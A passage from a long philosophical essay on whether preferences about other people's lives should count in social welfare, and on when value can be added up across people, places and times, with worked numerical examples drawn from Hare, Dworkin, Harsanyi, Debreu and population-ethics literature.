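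A treaty could do better for the two civilisations, but each would gain a point by cheating, so each needs a way to check on the other. An outsider might be able to see herds of cattle from far away, but inspectors would have to enter people's homes to find out whether families are arranging their children's marriages. Mutual abstention is worth two points to each civilisation, so one that would lose more than two points by admitting foreign inspectors will prefer to put up with its neighbour's custom. The scheme also gives people a reason to misrepresent themselves, and Chang notes that Edi Karni showed how cheats could manipulate Gibbard's version. A civilisation might take up an offensive custom that it doesn't care about, just to have something to trade.

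Restrictions on preferences could guide who gets a territory and where the borders run, if someone could find civilisations that put their own affairs first. But values change over generations, so a division meant to last for millions of years can't rely on the founders' tolerance. A constitution that depended on it would also fail the republican test, because each civilisation would be free only as long as its neighbours stayed tolerant.

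Chung's problem remains even when borders are undisputed, because borders determine where something happens but not whom it concerns. Suppose the second civilisation creates, on its own territory, exact copies of people who live in the first. It sees this as populating its own land. The first may believe that a copy of a person *is* that person, and therefore that its own citizens are living under foreign rule without their consent. A wall wouldn't resolve the dispute, since nothing has crossed the border. The two civilisations have to agree on what counts as happening to whom before they can divide anything.

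## Should preferences about other people's lives count in social welfare?

The Pareto principle can't settle most quarrels about how other people live, because some people want a practice to continue and others want it to stop. Utilitarians and many economists would choose the outcome with more *social welfare*, a measure of how well the members of a society are doing taken together. They often assume that a person does well to the extent that she gets what she prefers, and those who do must decide whether to count her preferences about her neighbours' lives.

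Suppose ten people follow a custom that is worth 50 to each of them, and 1,000 others each lose 1 because they hate to think of it going on. If we count everything, the custom brings a gain of 500 and a loss of 1,000, so we should ban it. We should permit it if we leave out the objectors' distaste, because only the gain of 500 remains. Counting everything also makes the verdict depend on how many people follow the custom. With 21 followers, the gain would be 1,050 and we should permit it, although each follower would have no more at stake than before.

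Chang quotes a harsher version that the philosopher Bernard Williams published in 1973. A society contains a small minority, and the prejudiced majority finds "even the knowledge of its presence" disagreeable. Somebody proposes removing the minority. Williams thought a utilitarian calculation might well favour the proposal, especially if the minority was very small and the prejudice very severe. He asked whether the unpleasant experiences of prejudiced people should count at all.

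### Would the sum ever come out that way?

The philosopher R. M. Hare answered examples of this kind in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He accepted that if a Nazi's desire to have no Jews around were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering needed to satisfy it, utilitarianism would require satisfying it. But he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had ever wanted anything that much. He argued similarly that a sadist's victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, that the sadist can find other pleasures or even a cure, and that letting him have his way would have terrible side effects.

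Hare also argued that we should distrust our horror at such examples. In everyday life, people are hurried, ill-informed and tempted to favour themselves, so they need simple moral principles, whereas an archangel who knew all the facts could work out each case separately. Good parents teach their children these principles so firmly that breaking them feels repugnant, but they choose the principles for situations the children are likely to meet. Our revulsion at indulging a superhumanly passionate Nazi is therefore weak evidence that indulging him would be wrong.

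Chang replies that the objectors don't need superhuman passions if there are enough of them. If each of N objectors loses d and each of M followers gains g, counting everything favours a ban whenever

N × d > M × g.

However small each objector's loss d is, a large enough number of objectors N will outweigh the followers' gains. If ten followers gain 50 each, 501 objectors who lose 1 each outweigh them, as do 50,001 who lose a hundredth each. The economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, conceded that with enough Nazis and few enough Jews such a sum would favour genocide. Hare thought the necessary ratio would still be unrealistically high. That is harder to believe of a civilisation with trillions of members, most of whom might mildly dislike a few eccentrics. Giving distaste a lower weight doesn't solve the problem, because dividing the weight by a hundred just multiplies the required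 number of objectors by a hundred.

Hare also hoped that good institutions would change people's desires, and sometimes they do. If living beside the custom for ten years reduced each objector's loss from 1 to 0.4, the total loss would fall to 400 and the custom could stay. But as Chang says, we would oppose persecution even if we knew the prejudice was incurable. He adds that even in ordinary cases, without unrealistic numbers, a little xenophobia or racism is enough to change the result when the other arguments about an immigration rule or a segregated school are finely balanced.

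Hare is probably right that intuition is a poor guide to enormous numbers. But people who reject the ban usually think that the distaste of 1,000 people is no reason for it at all, rather than a reason that is too weak.

### Reasons to leave some preferences out

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's feeling for his own opinion is not on a par with the feeling of someone offended that he holds it, just as an owner's desire to keep his purse is not on a par with a thief's desire to take it. The thief doesn't gain a better claim by wanting the money more. Sen and Williams suggest that in a case like Prude's, a desire about someone else's reading may matter less than a weaker desire about one's own. In 1979, a British committee on obscenity chaired by Williams wrote that if we could coerce people because the mere thought of their acts upsets others, "one would be denying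 any substantive individual liberty at all" (quoted in Dworkin's *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, 1981).

Mill's comparison assumes that we already know who owns the purse. That seems clear when the dispute is about a person's opinions or books, but it is much less clear when it is about a public street or the treatment of a child.

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, tried to show that utilitarianism itself requires excluding preferences about other people's lives. He called a preference about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities *personal*, and a preference about what other people do or get *external*. A white applicant to a law school that excludes black students may have a personal preference for the policy because it improves his chances, and an external one because he despises black people. Most nosy preferences are external, but some external preferences aren't nosy,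 such as a father's hopes for the child in his own house, which don't concern anything outside his household.

Dworkin complained that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine, which would do an orphan 20 units of good or another child 10. The other child has 20 relatives who would each gain 1 from her recovery. If we count the relatives' gains, she gets the medicine by 30 to 20, and the orphan goes without because nobody else would gain from his recovery.

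H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, suggested that leaving such preferences out is undercounting. The grandmother's grief is her own and enters the sum only once, and if we ignore it, we treat her as though she had nothing to lose. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what Dworkin had to prove. Dworkin later explained that he had meant "double counting" only as a summary of his argument.

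Dworkin imagines a constitution that gives the preferences of a woman called Sarah twice the weight of anyone else's. This would plainly not treat people as equals. Suppose instead that the constitution is neutral, but many citizens love Sarah and want her preferences to count double. If officials include that wish in their calculations, Sarah gets much more than she otherwise would, and the neutral constitution has nearly the same effect as the biased one. The same applies to a Nazi who wants Jews to have less because of who they are. Under utilitarianism, nobody's preferences deserve less weight for such a reason. Dworkin concludes that a utilitarian can't consistently work to satisfy the Nazi, because that would mean working for a theory that a utilitarian must regard as false.

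But a utilitarian could say that the Nazi's theory is false and his disappointment is real, and that only the disappointment counts. Dworkin calls this reply "too quick". *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) doubts that there is any contradiction. If the Nazi's preference prevailed, utilitarian arithmetic would justify his policy, but he claims a different justification for it. Chang also finds no contradiction, but thinks the result is awkward because a utilitarian who counts political beliefs has to poll people's opinions and satisfy views she considers baseless, at the expense of people who don't share them. Dworkin's argument also excludes too much, because if it rules out the Nazi's preference, it rules out the preference of anyone who wants society to follow a theory of justice other than utilitarianism, including theories that treat people as equals.

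Chang retells an example of Sen's in which a government makes a poor man better off at a rich man's expense. It can give him some of the rich man's money, or it can let him torture the rich man, which he would enjoy. If each man's utility is the same either way, a theory that ranks outcomes only by utility levels gives no reason to prefer the transfer. Harsanyi avoided this result by leaving sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of social utility. He argued that utilitarian duties to other people rest on general goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards X could oblige anyone to help X hurt Y out of spite. On his view, a spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but the spiteful part of his personality doesn't count towards social utility.

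Before applying this filter, Harsanyi replaced people's actual preferences with their *true preferences*, those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned as carefully as possible. That removes any prejudice that depends on a false rumour, but he still needed the filter to remove clear-headed malice.

Envy can have stranger effects than the preferences of Sen's torturer. If the 1,001 civilisations envied one another's wealth as much as they dislike one another's customs, giving everyone an extra unit of wealth would leave each of them worse off. If social welfare included envy, the best policy would be to make everyone as poor as possible, and every civilisation would vote for it. Anyone who refuses to count envy must therefore be willing to overrule a unanimous preference. Chang avoids having to do so by filtering preferences only when people disagree, and by letting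 people trade away the rights that the filter protects.

The political theorist Robert Goodin calls such filtering "laundering preferences". In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), he contrasts two ways to protect a despised minority. An *output filter*, such as a constitutional right, lets the majority's hatred enter the calculation but forbids certain results. An *input filter* keeps the hatred out of the calculation. Goodin prefers input filters because it degrades people when their society officially weighs others' contempt for them, even if the contempt doesn't prevail. The United States Supreme Court took a similar approach in a 1984 case that Chang cites, ruling that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she had married a man of another race. The Court said that private biases might be beyond the law's reach, but "the law cannot, directly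 or indirectly, give them effect".

Goodin thinks that voters already launder their own preferences to some extent. Americans, for example, tend to reward politicians for national prosperity rather than for improvements in their own finances. But a voter who puts principle before self-interest drops her personal preferences and keeps her external ones, which is the opposite of what Dworkin wanted. Goodin admits that this wouldn't filter out "principled malevolence", so he also proposes that legislatures forbid members to insult groups of citizens, as they already forbid members to insult one another. He concedes that racist bills could still pass with politer justifications. Such a rule might protect the ten followers' self-respect, but it wouldn't protect their custom.

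### Love, self-denial and conviction

A rule broad enough to exclude every meddlesome preference also excludes people's wishes for others to do well. Dworkin accepted this. Harsanyi at first counted affection for family and friends among people's personal preferences, but later agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences. Goodwill changes the ranking of outcomes only when people care more about some people than others. If 1,001 people each gained 0.003 from every unit that anyone else gained, every total would be four times as large and their ranking would stay the same. In the medicine example, the relatives' love changes the result because it is all for one child.

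This makes the exclusion less heartless than it sounds, since a government can ignore the relatives' love when it allocates medicine without stopping them from acting on it. But the relatives would still grieve, and anyone who measures welfare by satisfied preferences needs a reason to say either that this grief doesn't reduce anyone's welfare or that it does but the government should ignore it. The second claim is easier to believe.

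Preferences about one's own life can also depend on opinions about other people. Dworkin once suggested excluding the preference of an ascetic who consumes less so that others can have more, because it derives from a moral theory. Chang objects that the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling then wouldn't count either, so officials would have to treat their recycling as a distortion and try to reduce it. He would count every preference about one's own life, whatever its basis. A woman's wish not to encounter pornography would count even if her reasons were moral, as long as it concerned her own experience and not how others should live.

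That seems right for the ascetic, but it also allows the preferences of Williams's prejudiced majority to count again. Each of them can say that he has no opinion about how the minority should live and only wants a life in which he never has to think about them. Chang points out that if the "goods" a person can enjoy include the satisfaction of his external preferences, every external preference becomes a personal one. He suggests that Dworkin must have had a narrower definition in mind, perhaps one restricted to sensory or physical experiences. But that definition would still include the nausea a man feels at the sight of a mixed-race couple. To exclude it, we have to consider what causes the nausea as well as whose life it affects.

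Moral convictions cause a different problem, because people who hold them aren't asking for satisfaction. If the 1,000 objectors think the custom is wicked, they think it would be wicked even if nobody minded it. A utilitarian who bans it because each of them loses 1 unit of welfare does what they want for a reason they would find almost insulting. Brian Barry, whom Chang cites, thought it would be eccentric for a utilitarian to include Barry's own judgment about social welfare as an ingredient in her judgment. She should assess the objectors' argument on its merits, regardless of how many of them there are.

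This is a good reason not to treat convictions as tastes, but it does not settle whether the distress that convictions cause should count. Williams suggested that utilitarians leave out pain that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. Under that rule, a widow's anguish when vandals damage her husband's grave might not count if it depends on believing that he knows about the damage. Few people would want a government to be so sure she is wrong that it ignores her anguish.

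### Who else is in the sum?

Suppose the custom is a blood sport in which the ten followers torment 100 animals, and each animal loses 20. The verdict depends on whom we count.

| Counted besides the ten followers | Gain | Loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 500 | 0 | Permit |
| The 1,000 objectors | 500 | 1,000 | Ban |
| The 100 animals | 500 | 2,000 | Ban |
| Objectors and animals | 500 | 3,000 | Ban |

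If we count the animals, we can safely ignore the objectors, because the animals' suffering is reason enough to condemn the sport. If we don't, only the objectors' distress reflects the cruelty in the sum, and excluding it would leave the sport with no recorded loss. But their distress is a bad substitute for the animals' pain. If 600 of them forgot about the sport, the recorded loss would fall to 400 and we would permit the sport, although the animals would suffer as much as before.

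People disagree about how much animals matter. Suppose we multiply their suffering by a weight w, where 0 means it has no moral importance and 1 means it matters as much as a human's. The total loss is then 2,000w, and we should ban the sport if w is greater than a quarter. We can't determine w by excluding external preferences.

Harsanyi's own model of moral judgment doesn't tell us either. He proposed that we judge a society as though we had an equal chance of being each of its n members, so that social welfare is their average utility:

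(U₁ + U₂ + ... + Uₙ) / n.

If the members are the 1,010 humans and we ignore the objectors' distaste, the sport raises the average by about 0.5. With the 100 animals added as full members, it lowers the average by about 1.35. Whether the sport raises or lowers the average therefore depends on who is in the lottery, so we have to choose the members before applying the model.

The objectors have an opinion about whose welfare should count, which is an external preference by Dworkin's definition. If we exclude it for that reason, we let whoever drew up the list of members settle the dispute. In a society that counted only free citizens, an abolitionist's view that slaves should count would have been excluded in the same way. The sensible course is to treat "these creatures matter" as a claim that may be true or false, and to examine it before adding up anyone's welfare. We can do this without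 giving any weight to the objectors' own distress.

Counting the victims still won't satisfy every objector. If the sport used only ten animals, their loss would be 200 even at full weight, less than the followers' gain of 500, so the sum would permit it. If the followers enjoy the animals' pain, Harsanyi's filter removes their 500 units, and any suffering is enough to justify a ban. If they enjoy the exercise and the company, their gain counts in full. Someone who thinks no amount of sport can justify torment disagrees with adding up gains and losses this way, and filtering preferences won't settle that disagreement.

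### Content, motive and domain

The proposals rest on three grounds for ignoring a preference. Dworkin's argument about the Nazi concerns the *content* of a preference, or what it asks for. Harsanyi's argument about spite concerns its *motive*. Mill's purse analogy and Dworkin's definition of an external preference concern whose *domain* the preference is about, where each person's domain is her own life. The same preference can be excluded on one ground but not on another.

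| Ground | Ignore a preference if | Hating a minority's customs | Wanting no suffering anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | it asks that some people count for less | Depends on what the objector wants | Count it |
| Motive | it comes from malice, envy or spite | Depends on why he wants it | Count it |
| Domain | it concerns someone else's life | Ignore it | Ignore it, except for one's own suffering |

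A test based on content excludes the wish that members of a minority should have less because of who they are, but not the wish that nobody should follow a certain custom, even if only the minority wants to follow it. The legal scholar Larry Alexander, whom Chang cites, observes that someone can believe that heterosexuality is the only proper form of sexuality without believing that gay people are worth less. The wish for no suffering anywhere passes easily, since it shows equal concern for everyone. But it would fail Dworkin's broader test if its holder would sacrifice any amount of happiness to prevent a little suffering, because that view competes with utilitarianism.

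To discount malicious objections, we have to know why people object, and they may not know themselves. If 600 of the 1,000 objectors are malicious and the rest are devout, only 400 units of loss remain against the custom's 500 units of benefit, and it survives. If only 300 are malicious, 700 units of loss remain and we should ban it. No government could find out how many are malicious. Dworkin saw this difficulty when he considered people who object to pornographic displays in the street. Some hate themselves for looking, and some hate being reminded of what their neighbours get away with. He doubted that our vocabulary for motives could separate moral condemnation from taste. He proposed that when motives are mixed, the law may impose small burdens on the people others object to, such as a longer walk to the shop, but not serious ones.

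Harsanyi's list of bad motives is also questionable. Resentment can be a response to real injustice, as it may have been for some of the players in Warwick who paid to destroy other players' unearned money. Excluding all resentment would favour whoever had caused it.

The domain ground is the easiest to apply, and it protects the minority whatever the majority's motives are. But it treats compassion for distant victims the same as hatred of a neighbour's religion. In a note to *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi considers preferences about the distant future and remote parts of the universe. He expects a sensible person to give them such low priority that they hardly affect her utility, and says that social utility should exclude them anyway, along with all other external preferences. The claim about low priority may be true of most people, but it is false of anyone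 with an additive, universe-wide value, for whom nearly everything that matters is remote.

Excluding preferences about other people's lives still has some merit. As Voorhoeve reports, the philosopher Richard Arneson identified a person's welfare with the satisfaction of the self-regarding preferences she would have if she were ideally rational. On this view, someone who wants no suffering anywhere is no worse off when a stranger suffers in another galaxy. She might well agree, because her complaint is that the stranger is being hurt. She would hardly be satisfied if an official recorded a small loss for her and none for the stranger.

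But a party's territory differs from a person's own life because others can live in it. If the owner of a galaxy fills it with creatures that suffer, the creatures' wish to be spared concerns their own lives, so neither Mill nor Dworkin gives us a reason to ignore it. We would ignore it anyway if we divided the future so that everything inside a border was the owner's business.

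## When can value be added up person by person and place by place?

Suppose a woman runs one of ten galaxies and wants average welfare across the whole universe to be as high as possible. She may have no complaint about how the other nine owners run theirs. But she can't tell whether to settle another planet with people who would lead fairly good lives, because the settlers would raise the average if people in the other galaxies are miserable and lower it if those people are very happy. Her value isn't separable, so she can't judge her own plans without knowing how well people live in the other galaxies.

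Weirich observes that separability makes options simpler to evaluate. If each of the ten galaxies can be either a wilderness or a city, there are 1,024 possible universes, and a value that depends on the combination may need a separate score for each universe. An additive value needs only twenty scores, two for each galaxy.

### People, places and times

A value can be separable under one way of dividing up the world but not under another. In 2023 the philosopher Kalle Grill proposed averaging the lifetime welfare of the people born in each period and then adding up these averages. His view is separable across periods but not across people, because a new life counts as an improvement only if it raises the average for its own generation.

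Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, show that adding up the average welfare of each period can go badly wrong. Suppose two people born in period 1 have welfare 21 and 31, and one person born in period 2 has welfare 11. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. Now suppose the person at 21 is born in period 2 instead, and everybody has one unit less welfare. The averages rise to 30 and 15, which add up to 45, so on Grill's view this is an improvement, although all three people are worse off. The same thing could happen if we added up the averages of galaxies and someone moved from a rich galaxy to a poor one.

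Economists rely on separability across times when they discount later wellbeing, because they can only discount wellbeing that has a date. The Global Priorities Institute's *Population, separability, and discounting*, a seminar outline, warns that this makes it hard to account for the value of extending people's lives. For example, one person might live for 80 good years, or two people might live for 40 equally good years each, one after the other. In both cases exactly one person is alive and doing equally well at every moment, so adding up the moments gives the same total. Anyone who thinks it is worse to die at 40 has to consider whole lives rather than separate moments.

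### From separability to a sum

A separable value tells us that an improvement in one domain is good whatever happens elsewhere, but not how to weigh it against a loss in another domain. For that we would like a score for each domain and a total. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that a ranking of states (x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ) has this form under certain conditions. There are then functions f₁ to fₙ such that one state is better than another exactly when it has a higher total

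V = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + fₙ(xₙ).

The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, where continuity means that a small enough change never reverses a strict preference. Conditions in each domain must be able to vary smoothly, and at least three domains must matter. Every *group* of domains must also be separable from the rest, which is a stronger requirement than each domain being separable by itself. The patriot who considers foreign affairs only to break ties has a ranking that isn't continuous, so no sum can reproduce it.

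When the conditions hold, we can choose the zero point of each function and a common unit, but everything else about the scores is fixed. A party can therefore say how large an improvement in one galaxy would make up for a given loss in another.

A value can meet these conditions even if it isn't written as a sum. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest treating the value of the future as the product of many factors, so that a very low score on any one of them removes most of the value. But if every factor is positive, ranking futures by this product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms.

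With ten galaxies there are 1,022 groups to check for separability, leaving out the empty group and the whole set. In 1968 the economist W. M. Gorman proved a theorem that makes this much easier. If galaxies A and B together are separable from the rest, and so are B and C together, then A, B and C are each separable, and so are A and C together and all three together. For ten galaxies in a row, it is therefore enough to check the nine neighbouring pairs. However, the theorem requires strict separability, which means that an improvement within a group always improves the whole. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples where the theorem fails because some improvements make no difference.

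The requirement of three domains may seem like a technicality, but a mild concern for equality shows why it matters. Suppose there are two domains, and someone scores the world by adding three times the welfare of the worse-off domain to the welfare of the better-off one. Any improvement in either domain raises the score, so each domain is separable. Suppose we could nevertheless reproduce her ranking by adding up a score f for each domain. Because she treats the domains alike, we can use the same f for both, and we can set f(0) to 0. She is indifferent between

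- welfare of 0 and 4, and welfare of 1 and 1, so f(4) = 2f(1);
- welfare of 0 and 5, and welfare of 1 and 2, so f(5) = f(1) + f(2);
- welfare of 1 and 5, and welfare of 2 and 2, so f(1) + f(5) = 2f(2).

Substituting the second equation into the third gives f(2) = 2f(1) = f(4). But she thinks raising a domain from 2 to 4 is always an improvement, which requires f(4) to be higher than f(2), so no sum can reproduce her ranking.

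With two domains, her score is twice the total welfare minus the gap between them. With three, the matching formula is three times the total minus the gaps between all three pairs, which gives weights of 5, 3 and 1 to the worst-off, middle and best-off domains. Suppose two of the domains have either welfare of 1 and 5 or welfare of 2 and 3. If the third domain is at 0, she prefers 2 and 3, by 9 points to 8. If the third is at 10, she prefers 1 and 5, by 30 points to 29. The problem is that her ranking of the pair depends on the third domain, so the pair isn't separable even though each domain is separable by itself.

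*Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* gives further counterexamples. Separability alone guarantees a sum only if at least three components are "solvable", which roughly means that we can adjust them finely enough to balance changes elsewhere. Two are enough if the ranking also meets the Thomsen condition, a requirement on how trade-offs between components fit together.

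### What Harsanyi's theorem adds

Debreu's theorem assumes separability. In 1955 Harsanyi instead used assumptions about risk to show that value can be added up person by person. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, distinguish this result from his better-known argument about having an equal chance of being anyone in society.

Harsanyi considered lotteries over social states. He assumed that each person ranks lotteries by their expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. He assumed that society's ranking of lotteries has the same structure. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too. It follows that society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities,

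W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + ... + aₙUₙ.

The weights are all positive if society also prefers one lottery to another whenever some people prefer it and nobody prefers the other. They are unique, apart from a common scale, if for each person there is some pair of lotteries between which only that person has a preference.

A coin toss shows how risk leads to a sum. Ann and Bob can each end up with a utility of 0 or 1.

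| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| Lottery 2 | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |

Each of them has a half chance of 1 in both lotteries, so both are indifferent and society must be indifferent as well. If W(a, b) is the social value of Ann's having a and Bob's having b, then

½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1) = ½W(1, 1) + ½W(0, 0).

Rearranging gives W(1, 0) − W(0, 0) = W(1, 1) − W(0, 1), so Ann's gain is worth the same to society whether Bob has 0 or 1.

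An egalitarian will probably prefer the second lottery, because Ann and Bob are certain to end up equal. She can keep this preference only by rejecting one of Harsanyi's assumptions, most likely the one that society must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever each person is. Ann and Bob care about their own chances, but the egalitarian also knows that the first lottery will leave one of them worse off than the other however the coin lands. It is reasonable to care about that inequality, so the theorem probably won't change her mind. But it does show that she can't dismiss additivity as a simplification, because rejecting it commits her to a view about risk.

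Sen raised a different objection, which the economist John Weymark later made formal and the philosopher John Broome calls the "standard objection". The utilities in the theorem represent people's preferences between lotteries, and they need not measure how well off people are. Suppose each person's welfare is the cube of her utility, and society gives everyone's utility equal weight. Society will then be indifferent between giving two people welfare of 8 and 0 and giving them welfare of 1 and 1, because their utilities add up to 2 in both cases, even though total welfare is 8 in the first and 2 in the second. This weakens the theorem as a proof of utilitarianism, but it does less damage to the claim that value is additive, because society is still adding up a score for each person.

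The theorem also assumes that the same people exist whatever happens. Fleurbaey and colleagues point out that total and average utilitarianism then rank outcomes the same way, since dividing by a fixed number of people doesn't change the order. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether to add up welfare or average it when our choices affect who will exist.

*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) extends this line of argument to changing populations. In its opening example, Ann has welfare 1 in one state of the world and doesn't exist in the other, whatever we choose. Bob exists in both. One prospect gives him 1 in the state where Ann exists and 7 in the state where she doesn't, while the other gives him 9 and 1. If the states are equally likely, Bob should prefer the second prospect, because it replaces a half chance of 7 with a half chance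 of 9. The average welfare of the people who exist is 1 or 7 in the first prospect and 5 or 1 in the second, so the expected average is 4 in the first and 3 in the second. Someone who maximises expected average welfare must therefore choose the first, although it is worse for Bob and makes no difference to Ann. The paper shows that, given its other axioms, the principle that we should choose the prospect that is better for Bob leads to an additive form of utilitarianism.

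### Adding ten people

Theories about the value of populations disagree most clearly about what happens when we add people. Suppose we can create ten people with welfare 5, and ten other people will exist either way. The table shows how much the newcomers add to the score if the others have welfare 3 and if they have welfare 8.

| View | Score of a population | Others at 3 | Others at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
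| Total | Sum of welfare | +50 | +50 |
| Critical-level | Sum of welfare above 4, minus shortfalls below it | +10 | +10 |
| Prioritarian | Sum of the square roots of welfare | +22.4 | +22.4 |
| Average | Total welfare divided by the number of people, n | +1 | −1.5 |
| Variable-value | Average welfare × n/(n + 5) | +1.2 | −0.13 |
| Egalitarian | Total welfare minus 0.4 × n × the average gap between two people | +42 | +38 |

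The average rises from 3 to 4 in one case and falls from 8 to 6.5 in the other, while the total rises by 50 in both. The total, critical-level and prioritarian views are additive. On a critical-level view, a new life makes the world better if its welfare is above a set level. On a prioritarian view, a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. The critical level of 4 and the square root are just examples. The other three views aren't separable across lives. Tarsney and Thomas describe variable-value views as a compromise, on which extra lives at the average level make the world better, but by less and less as the population grows.

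*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) observes that average utilitarianism has no fixed critical level. Adding a person leaves the average unchanged only if their life is exactly as good as the existing average, so the critical level is 3 in a population that averages 3 and 8 in one that averages 8. Separability rules this out, because it lets us ignore anyone who exists either way. If adding a person at some level leaves one population exactly as good as before, adding a person at that level must leave every other population exactly as good too.

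Some people give up separability to escape the *Repugnant Conclusion*, Derek Parfit's name for the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any smaller population of excellent lives. The total view implies it. For example, 1,000 people at 0.1 have a higher total than ten people at 8. The average view avoids it but has other strange implications. Tarsney and colleagues point out that if ten people have welfare 10, the average view favors adding one person at −1, which lowers the average to 9, over adding two people at 1, which lowers it to 8.5. A positive critical level causes similar trouble. With a critical level of 4, adding ten people at 3 lowers total value by 10, while adding one person at −1 lowers it by only 5. So views that keep separability and views that give it up both have some unwelcome results.

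### Should the ancient Egyptians affect whether to have a child?

The best-known argument for separability starts from a couple deciding whether to have a child. On the average view, a child with a good life makes the world better only if her welfare is above the average for everyone who ever lives. The couple would therefore need to know how happy people were in the distant past. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Parfit gave it its usual form in 1984 by using the ancient Egyptians as the example. It seems absurd that the couple's decision should depend on research in Egyptology.

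The natural lesson is that we should ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect. If this holds however we divide people into affected and unaffected groups, value is separable across lives. Tarsney and colleagues, citing Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson among others, explain that separability leads to an additive view under a few more assumptions. Who has which level of welfare must not matter, any two populations must be comparable, more welfare for someone and less for nobody must be better, and small changes in welfare must not cause jumps in value. Additive views include the total, critical-level and prioritarian views.

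Grill tried to escape the objection without accepting full separability by averaging only over people born at about the same time. This makes the Egyptians irrelevant to a couple deciding today whether to have a child, but relevant to a couple in Mesoamerica at the time of the pharaohs, who had no way of knowing that Egypt existed. If animals count, a couple might have reason to avoid having a child in a year when cicadas hatch, because their vast number would affect the average. Tarsney and colleagues think it equally implausible that the welfare of aliens in distant galaxies should affect such a choice.

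But they don't claim that every exception to separability is absurd. Some egalitarians object only to inequality between people with certain relationships, such as trading with one another or belonging to the same political community. On this view, it might be wrong to create a child whose life would be slightly good but much worse than her neighbours' lives. The neighbours' welfare seems relevant to that decision in a way that the Egyptians' doesn't.

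This is a good reply, and it limits the Egyptology argument, which strongly supports separability between people who have nothing to do with each other but only weakly supports it within a community. We could therefore judge each community as a whole and then add up the communities, but there may be no point at which one community stops and the next begins, because relationships form chains. A woman may trade with a neighbour who trades with a foreigner she has never dealt with. This approach would suit galaxies whose inhabitants never deal with one another much better than it suits countries.

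### Equality, diversity and the shape of history

Prioritarianism gives egalitarians some of what they want while keeping value separable. Like an egalitarian, a prioritarian would take from the rich to give to the poor, because she thinks a unit of welfare counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. But she cares about how badly off the poor are, not how far they are behind the rich. If everyone in one galaxy has an excellent life and everyone in another has a life ten times better, she may see little to regret, whereas an egalitarian may see a great injustice.

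A division could easily produce such a gap. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future in which groups pursue different ways of life. Some people live short, natural human lives, while others live enhanced or digital lives that are extraordinarily long and wonderful. Each group might have exactly the life it wants. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself could still consider this future a moral catastrophe, even if they found no fault with any group's way of life.

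We also can't tell whether people are treated equally by looking at one case at a time. Suppose one domain punishes a theft with one year in prison and another punishes an identical theft with five. A judge might consider either sentence acceptable and still object that the thieves received different ones. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that many natural priorities are inseparable in this way, because they concern how a rule distributes benefits and harms or whether it treats related cases consistently.

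Diversity can conflict with separability even when nobody is worse off than anyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future of almost identical lives, each designed to be as good as possible, could lose nearly all its value if diversity matters. A defender of separability might say that variety is good only because people enjoy it, so it already counts as part of their welfare. That explains why a person would want a varied diet, but not why some people regret the loss of the last speaker of a language in a place no one visits.

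Others care about the shape of a whole history. They may think it better for a civilisation to climb out of misery than to sink into it, even if the total welfare is the same. That preference alone doesn't violate separability, since we could simply give later centuries more weight. But suppose someone scores a history by adding up the welfare of its centuries and subtracting every fall from one century to the next. The next two centuries can have welfare of 4 and 6, or 7 and 4. If the last century was at 2, 4 and 6 is the better choice, by 10 points to 8. If the last century was at 9, 7 and 4 is better, by 6 points to 5. (Both comparisons leave out the last century's own welfare, which is the same either way.)

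Here the past affects what we should do for people who have not yet been born, which seemed absurd in the case of the Egyptians. A defender could reply that history is like a story, and we can't judge a chapter without knowing what came before. This reply has some force when a people sees itself as continuing the work of its ancestors, but much less when someone asks a couple to endure a worse century so that human welfare will follow a better pattern over time.

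### What one party must know about the others

In a division, someone with a non-separable value can't work out what to do with her share, or how much it is worth, until she knows what the other parties will do with theirs. She may need this information even if she approves of everything they do.

Suppose two civilisations both value cultural diversity, and each can build a culture of poets or a culture of mathematicians. The first culture of poets is worth 10 and the first culture of mathematicians is worth 9, but a second copy of either adds only 3. If both build poets because that culture is worth more on its own, the total is 13. If they build different ones, it is 19. They only need to agree on who builds what, since neither objects to the other's poets and neither would gain by restraining or punishing the other.

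If they can't communicate, they can still do better than choosing poets for certain. If each tosses a fair coin, they build different cultures half the time, and the expected total is 15.75. Civilisations with opposed customs would be tempted to cheat on a treaty, but these two would keep any agreement they could reach.

Relations are less friendly when the parties have different values. In a 2020 version of their paper, Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian. The galaxies can exchange messages but can't otherwise affect each other. The Andromedans could create an enormous number of small, short-lived animals with bland experiences and welfare close to zero, and send proof that the animals exist. This would make the people of the Milky Way behave more like total utilitarians.

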